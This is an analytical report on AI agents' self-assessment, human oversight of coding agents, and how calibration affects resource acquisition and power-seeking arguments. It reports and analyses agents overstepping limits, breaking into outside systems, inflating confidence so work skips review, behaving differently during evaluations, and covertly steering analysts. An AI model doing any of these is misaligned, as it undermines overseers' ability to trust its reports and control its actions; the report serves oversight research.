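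Agents also often fill in details that a request leaves out. Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*, a Romanian news report, describes a test of three coding agents on 2,208 incomplete requests to manage computer systems. Depending on the agent, 56% to 68% of runs broke at least one limit set for the scenario, and warnings about the consequences did not significantly reduce the agents' tendency to go ahead when the target was unclear. A plain rule, which doesn't depend on the agent judging its own chances of success, had more effect in another study that Playtech covers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, went beyond the request in 17.1% of tests, but in none when its instructions included a sentence requiring the user's consent.

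### How often deployed agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analyzes millions of interactions through Claude Code and the company's API. Claude Code stopped to ask more often as tasks became more complex. On the most complex goals, according to the software company Cosmic, it asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns, while people interrupted it in 7.1%.

Cosmic takes this as a sign that the agent recognises its own uncertainty, but the reasons for stopping suggest a narrower reading. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* lists the most common ones as offering a choice between approaches (35%), collecting diagnostic information (21%) and clarifying a vague request (13%). An agent can need any of these even when it is sure it will succeed, or need none of them and still be likely to fail. Testing whether the agent asked at the right moments would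 require comparing the failure rates of turns where it asked and turns where it carried on.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones. As people gained experience with Claude Code, the share of sessions in which they automatically approved every action rose from about 20% to over 40%. They also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. Stepping in works only if the person notices the problem in time, which is harder when the agent's progress report is overconfident.

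### Whether the person catches the mistake

Handing a decision to a person helps only if the person examines it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to run a command. To see how many of these approvals are careful, Anthropic had a vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

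An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. These are the company's own figures for a feature it was promoting, and the testers worked in an environment where a mistake would not damage their own projects. People working on their own code might be more careful. Still, the decline over a session is a reason to want agents that are better at telling risky actions from safe ones. An agent that can't do this has to ask about many safe actions, which leaves the reviewer less attention for the risky ones.

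Users may think more carefully when an agent asks them fewer, larger questions. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run commands. Differences in care probably don't explain the whole gap, since most single commands are harmless and a user can reject a plan merely because they prefer another one.

Even an attentive reviewer may not judge independently of the agent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. They advised a fictional farmers' cooperative and made four choices, each between two well-supported options, according to UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI’s position in 86% of cases*. Without telling the analysts, the researchers had set each assistant to favour one option. The analysts chose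 that option 86% of the time, compared with about half expected without the assistant's influence. Those who had already formed a view changed it in 60% of the cases where the assistant disagreed.

Both options were reasonable, so the analysts were not necessarily making mistakes, and the trial covered only one task. But 77% used the assistant's arguments to explain their decisions, and only 15% named it as the source. An overseer who reads an agent's reasons for rating a patch 92% likely to work may be swayed in the same way. As a simple precaution, reviewers could record their own judgement before they see the agent's estimate, though the trial did not test this.

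### How far to rely on the estimates

The argument for using self-assessment is mostly practical. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, even an adversarial review by an agent cost about 50 cents per patch, while a programmer can take an hour to review a hundred-line patch. Self-assessment is also available before the agent has done any harm, whereas a record of outcomes shows failures only after they happen. Agents can also assess work that no program can test. When reviewers can check only part of the work, even a weak ranking by the agent's estimated chance of success is better than none. Training can improve that ranking, at least on tasks like those in the training data.

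However, the estimate comes from the same model as the work, so a misunderstanding that causes a mistake can also cause high confidence in the result. The estimate's accuracy also varies by type of task. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated when it had no accuracy figure. The estimate averaged 80%, close to the true 78%, but it was 38 points too low for one group of loan applications and 27 points too high for one group of online comments. An overseer who looked only at the average would have thought the model was well calibrated.

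An agent may also have a reason to misreport its confidence. If patches with a stated confidence above 0.7 skip review, and training rewards accepted patches, an agent gets more reward by reporting 0.71 for every patch. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested claimed high confidence on many tasks it had been told it would probably fail. Haunted Lighthouse (2026), a commentary on joint guidance from six national security agencies, highlights their warning that agents may behave correctly during an evaluation and return to risky shortcuts once it ends.

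An overseer can detect steady exaggeration by comparing the agent's stated confidence with its results on each type of task, then correct it by recalibrating the estimates. This record has to include work that skipped review. A person who checks only low-rated patches never learns how many of the highly rated ones are faulty, so a reviewer should also check a random sample of the accepted patches. If 59 randomly chosen patches contain no fault, the overseer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of accepted patches are faulty, because the chance of drawing 59 sound patches at a 5% fault rate is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 0.05.

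Stricter standards require far more evidence. By the same method, showing that fewer than 1% of cases are faulty takes 299 checks without a fault, and showing that fewer than 0.1% are faulty takes nearly 3,000. Few organisations will have 3,000 past cases of an agent deleting a production database. A good record on routine work is a poor substitute, because the accuracy of the estimates varies with the type of task, and an agent that misreports could be accurate on small tasks and exaggerate on a large one. The overseer therefore can't verify the confidence level that the decision rule requires when a single failure would do great damage.

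The alternative is to base limits on the damage an action could do, however confident the agent is. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent and need not increase it as the agent becomes more capable. Some users already set limits this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who lets the automated check handle most of his work but verifies every tool call himself when the agent touches live infrastructure. Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes to production systems.

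Official guidance also bases oversight mainly on the stakes. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and its international partners advise organisations to deploy agents in stages, limit them to low-risk tasks and monitor them continuously. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from IMDA, calls on deployers to restrict risk in advance by setting limits and permissions. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, Australia's standard for government bodies, calls for human review at key stages, the ability for people to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions, and documented escalation pathways. Within such limits, an agent's stated confidence can still be useful, for example in deciding which low-risk outputs a person reads first.

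To halt a run, the same standard calls for kill switches and rollback, which restores the last known safe state. An overseer can trigger these based on events that a program observes, without asking the agent to assess itself. For example, Claude Code resumes asking the user for approval after the automated check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

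## How self-assessment changes the risk from resource acquisition

An agent that accurately judges its chances of success is easier to oversee. It is also better at acquiring money, computing time and access to systems, because it wastes less on attempts that fail. How much this matters for safety depends partly on whether agents will tend to acquire resources.

### Why many goals give a reason to acquire resources

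In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that an advanced AI system can behave harmfully even if its goal is harmless. He predicted that such systems will have "drives", tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them, including a drive to acquire resources. His standard example is a chess-playing robot, which needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money to pay for chess books and tutors. A later restatement, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), says that the goal of playing chess gives the robot a motive to break into computers and rob banks.

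*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk on the original paper, makes the general argument that more space, time, matter and usable energy help with almost any goal. It also argues that a system with such a goal has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

Omohundro also predicted a drive towards self-knowledge. A system that can change its own software has reason to model itself carefully first, because a change can help or harm it from then on. He adds that it has an incentive to remove any irrational behaviour that wastes its resources, unless doing so would take too many. This suggests that overconfidence might not last in a very advanced agent, since an overconfident contractor loses money, which is a failure by its own standards.

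However, the irrationality in his example is inconsistency. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis would travel in circles and waste its money. But an agent that gives itself a 95% chance of success and a 5% chance of failure is consistent, even if it succeeds only half the time. It would need a record of its results to find the error, because its beliefs don't contradict each other.

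Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the argument its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some means would help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom counts resources among these means, but acquiring them may not be worthwhile for an agent that can't do so easily or lacks the technology to use them. Competition with equally powerful agents may also affect whether it is worthwhile. His strongest claims are about a superintelligence with no serious rivals, which would need less and less effort to acquire more resources.

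Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips, and for which acquiring resources has no downside. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32 and that each meets the specifications. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as no other action had a higher expected value. An agent that was completely certain after the first count would have no reason to do a second. In this case, a small and reasonable doubt about having succeeded leads the agent to acquire more resources than overconfidence would.

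### Objections to the argument

Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that even if resources would be useful to an agent, pursuing them may not be rational. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many ends, but trying to become one would take too much time and might fail. Similarly, an agent told to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the delivery by stopping to hoard resources.

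Gallow then considers an ideally rational agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. On this model, we shouldn't think the agent more likely than not to make choices that promote resource acquisition. But it is biased towards choices that leave less to chance and choices that give it more options later, and having more options may sometimes coincide with having more resources.

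Random desires are a poor model of an agent trained to repair software. Gallow mentions this concern but sets it aside. For an agent with a definite job, getting more computing time has benefits and drawbacks, and for some jobs the benefits will be greater.

Agents may also have more than one goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would serve many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. To argue for catastrophe, one has to show that agents will seek enough resources to permanently disempower humanity, not just that they will seek some. Thorstad accepts that agents' goals will probably differ somewhat from what people want, but some differences are harmless, such as putting slightly too much value on people drinking green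 tea.

Thorstad also thinks language models are less likely than simpler systems to misread their goals disastrously. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows the model understands the objection, but it is weak evidence of how a model would behave as an agent. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models' predictions of their own conduct barely correlated with what they did.

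Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that there is at least some truth in the argument that AI agents will tend to seek power. But the argument may predict little, because one can't always tell which of an agent's options would give it more power without knowing its final goals. It predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

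These objections weaken the claim that almost every agent will seek resources without limit. A particular agent might still seek them if the drawbacks are small enough, the attempt is likely enough to work, and doing so doesn't conflict with its other values. The agent has to estimate the drawbacks and the chance of success itself, so errors in its self-assessment affect what it tries to acquire.

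### When gaining resources is the task

Someone may give an agent the job of gaining resources, for example by trading or doing freelance work. An agent may also seek resources to help with another job, such as extra computing time for a difficult software repair. Self-assessment affects these two situations differently, although money an agent earns in one can pay for what it needs in the other.

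When an agent's job is to earn money, the contract model applies directly. Bostrom notes that formal models measure the value of information by how much it raises the expected value of the best decision. By that measure, perfect self-knowledge is worth 50 cents per offer on the dollar contracts, because an agent that knew only the base rate could at best break even.

The calculation is the same whether the agent is making money for a legitimate user, for a criminal, or for purposes of its own. Barkan and colleagues therefore think an agent that can foresee its failures has greater potential for misuse, for instance in a cyberattack.

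Self-knowledge is especially valuable when one failure ends the work. Suppose a freelance marketplace closes an agent's account after its first failed job. If a share q of the jobs it accepts would succeed, and the outcomes are independent, it completes an average of

q / (1 − q)

jobs before that failure. If half of all jobs are solvable and the agent can't tell which, it completes an average of one. An agent that accepts 60% of solvable jobs and 40% of unsolvable ones completes 1.5, while one that accepts 90% and 10% completes nine. The gain comes entirely from choosing better, and an account that lasts longer can do more good or more harm.

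Barkan and colleagues conclude that current models' poor awareness of their own capabilities limits the risk they pose in several scenarios where an AI system acts against people's wishes. But an overconfident agent attempts more and fails more often, and its failures may harm other people.

Suppose an agent borrows $1,000 to buy equipment for a job that pays $1,500 on success and nothing on failure, and the equipment has no resale value. If the agent estimates its chance of success at 95%, it expects to gain $425. If its true chance is 50%, it loses $250 on average. An agent with no other money can't repay the loan after a failure, so the lender bears the loss. Running out of money stops a reckless agent only if the money it loses is its own or its user stops supplying more.

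Anyone with records of an agent's results can also correct for its overconfidence by raising the threshold, and a criminal could keep such records as easily as an honest business. Some models also correct themselves, as the Claude Sonnet models partly did after their contracts failed. Barkan and colleagues observe that because the models act cautiously, a modest drop in overconfidence greatly reduces how many risky decisions they make. They also warn that calibration could improve quickly in future models.

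A higher threshold doesn't make an agent better at telling which tasks it can do. In their July 2025 post, Barkan and colleagues held the success rate fixed and found that newer models did no better. But success rates change, and an agent that can do most of the dollar contracts it is offered makes money by accepting them all. Poor self-assessment therefore limits an agent's earnings mainly while it still fails often or when its failures cost much more than its successes bring in.

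### When extra resources help with another task

An agent working on some other task has to decide whether additional resources are worth their price. Let V be the value of completing the task, k the price of the extra resources, p₀ the chance of success without them and p₁ the chance with them. The resources are worth acquiring when

(p₁ − p₀)V > k

Suppose success is worth 100 and extra computing time costs 10. The time is worth buying if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. If it would actually raise the chance from 0.4 to 0.6, an agent that estimates this correctly expects the time to add 20 in value, so it buys it. An overconfident agent that thinks the chance would rise from 0.9 to 0.95 expects the time to add only 5, so it doesn't buy it.

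Overconfidence can therefore reduce this kind of acquisition. No resource can raise the chance of success above 100%, so an agent that is more than 90% confident of completing a task worth 100 has no reason to pay 10 for a resource, however useful it really is. If Gemini 3 Pro acted on its advance estimates for software repairs, which averaged 99%, it would on average pay at most about 1 for help with such a task.

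Correcting the overconfidence would lead such an agent to seek more resources. This is often an improvement. For example, if the agent has to request computing time from its user, a better estimate lets it request time that is worth the expense, and the user can refuse. The danger arises when the agent can obtain the resources without asking.

Underconfidence can lead an agent to acquire too much. If success is worth 100, extra computing time that raises the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.95 is worth 5. An agent that believes the computing time would raise its chance from 0.5 to 0.7 would value it at 20, and so would pay 10 for it. This mistake could become more common with newer models, since Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its own finished programs in the *AgentTime* tests.

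The decision depends on how much the agent expects the resource to raise its chance of success. Overconfidence about the resource therefore makes the agent more willing to acquire it, whereas overconfidence about the task makes it less willing. An agent might correctly estimate its current chance at 0.4 but wrongly believe that more computing time would raise it to 0.9. It would then be willing to pay up to 50 for the extra time, regardless of what the time is actually worth.

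Getting hold of the resource may also be risky. Suppose the attempt succeeds with probability s, the agent pays k either way, and a failed attempt causes a further loss L. The expected gain is then

s(p₁ − p₀)V − k − (1 − s)L

In the same example, suppose the extra computing time actually raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6, and L is 50. The attempt is then worthwhile only if s is above about 86%. An agent that believes s is 90% expects to gain 3, so it goes ahead. If s is actually 50%, the agent loses 25 on average.

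For an agent that used to be overconfident about everything, better calibration therefore makes extra resources look more useful for a hard task, but makes risky ways of getting them look less attractive. Which effect is larger depends on the task and the resource. Neither the contract experiment nor the *BAGEN* study could measure this, because their agents had no way to obtain extra help or a larger budget.

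### Why calibration doesn't keep an agent within its permissions

None of these formulas has a term for permission. If an agent gains 20 from extra computing time and gives up 10 to get it, the result is the same whether the time belongs to the agent's user or to someone who hasn't agreed to share it. A perfectly calibrated agent that cared only about finishing the task would take it in both cases.

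A designer could try to fix this by adding a penalty for unauthorised acquisition. In the invented example, a guaranteed penalty of 50 on top of the price of 10 would deter an agent from taking a resource that raises its chance of success by 20 points, because the gain is only 20. But if the task were worth more than 300, the gain would exceed the combined 60 and the agent would take the resource anyway. The penalty also wouldn't deter an agent that expects to avoid it.

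A limit works more reliably if it removes the option, because it then doesn't depend on the value of the task or any estimate of success. Access controls do this from outside the agent. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank works similarly from within, since he isn't weighing the money against the chance of arrest. Either approach can fail. Omohundro predicts that an intelligent system will treat barriers to improving itself as problems to work around, and it might do the same with barriers to resources it needs.

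### Four combinations of self-assessment and aims

Whether better self-assessment makes an agent safer depends on the agent's aims, which here means the outcomes its choices tend to promote. The table compares agents of equal ability.

| | Aims match the overseer's | Aims conflict with the overseer's |
|---|---|---|
| Good self-assessment | Accepts jobs it can do, asks for extra resources when they are worth the price and gives useful forecasts | Picks attempts that are likely to work, gains more and leaves fewer failures for people to notice |
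| Poor self-assessment | Wastes money and makes commitments it can't keep, though an overseer with good records can correct much of this | Fails more often, which may alert the overseer, but may cause damage each time |

An AI purchasing agent whose aims match those of its overseer may still promise deliveries it can't arrange if it judges its own abilities poorly. Better self-assessment reduces these mistakes, which benefits the company. If the agent is instead diverting the company's money, poor self-assessment may lead it to try a transfer that fails and exposes it. With good self-assessment, it would be more likely to wait for a transfer that works.

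Even when aims conflict, better self-assessment sometimes reduces harm. An agent that would fail at nearly every harmful attempt may still do damage by trying, and accurate estimates would give it a reason not to try. As the agent becomes more capable, more of its harmful attempts would succeed, and accurate estimates would help it identify which ones. Self-assessment also complicates Tarsney's conclusion about agents close to near-absolute power, because an agent acts on its own estimate of how close it is. An overconfident agent might try to take power long before it had a real chance.

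An agent can estimate its chances accurately and still misreport them to its overseer. For example, the model tested by Arghal and colleagues exaggerated odds that the researchers had given it. If an agent's aims conflict with its overseer's, training that improves its private estimates may therefore help only the agent. Accurate self-assessment also affects whether an agent could deliberately underperform in tests or evade oversight.

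To decide whether an improvement is worth making, suppose it brings a benefit B if the aims match and causes additional harm H if they conflict. Let m be the probability of a conflict. The improvement has a positive expected value when (1 − m)B > mH, which gives

m < B / (B + H)

Suppose improving an agent's self-assessment brings a benefit of $1,000 if there is no conflict and causes $1 million of harm if there is one. The improvement is then worthwhile only if the probability of a conflict is below about 0.1%. If the agent can't reach anything valuable, the harm might be only $1,000, and the improvement is worthwhile whenever a conflict is less likely than not. Restricting what an agent can reach therefore makes it safer to improve the agent's self-assessment.

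m is hard to estimate. Bostrom's argument is a reason to take conflict seriously for very powerful agents, while Thorstad's objections suggest that serious conflict may be much less common than small differences in aims. Many agents may fall between the two columns of the table. For example, an agent could share its user's aim of finishing a repair but give too little weight to the limits on which systems it may enter. Better self-assessment would then improve its work on most repairs, but on a hard repair it could also help the agent see how much it would gain by exceeding those limits.

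Keeping agents overconfident would be a poor safeguard, because it harms honest users and anyone with enough performance data can undo it. An overseer can instead use a separate program to recalibrate the agent's forecasts, which provides corrected probabilities for planning and review without changing the agent's own estimates. However, recalibration can't improve discrimination, and an agent trained to discriminate better can use that ability in its own decisions.

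### What tests and incidents can show

A test of whether an agent can obtain money or computing time measures its ability, but agents with the same score can pose very different risks. Suppose two agents can each complete 20% of a set of tasks, and each task earns a dollar on success and loses a dollar on failure. An agent that accepts every task loses an average of 60 cents per offer, while one that knows exactly which tasks it can complete accepts only those and gains an average of 20 cents. A test that requires both to attempt every task would give them the same score. To tell them apart, evaluators would have to let the agents decline tasks and record each agent's estimate of its chances beforehand.

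Barkan and colleagues suggest repeating their contract experiment with longer tasks that a model can't solve in hidden reasoning. They also propose measuring how confident models are before they attempt tasks that test dangerous capabilities, since the current results come from ordinary programming.

In an experiment on extra resources, researchers could give agents a hard task and two sources of the same help, one they may use and one they have been told not to use. The researchers could vary how much the help improves the chance of success and ask the agents to estimate their chances with and without it. They could then correct the agents' overconfidence and see whether the agents use the forbidden source more. If so, changes in their use of the permitted source would show whether they simply wanted more help or had become less willing to respect the limit.

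Real incidents are harder to interpret. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported the break-in the following month. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached the systems of three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

Investigators can't tell from a break-in alone how likely the agent thought it was to succeed. To show that miscalibration contributed, they would need the agent's estimates from before it acted and evidence of how often such attempts work. They would also need reason to think that the agent would have held back if its estimates had been accurate, because an agent with accurate estimates and little regard for its permissions could have done the same thing.
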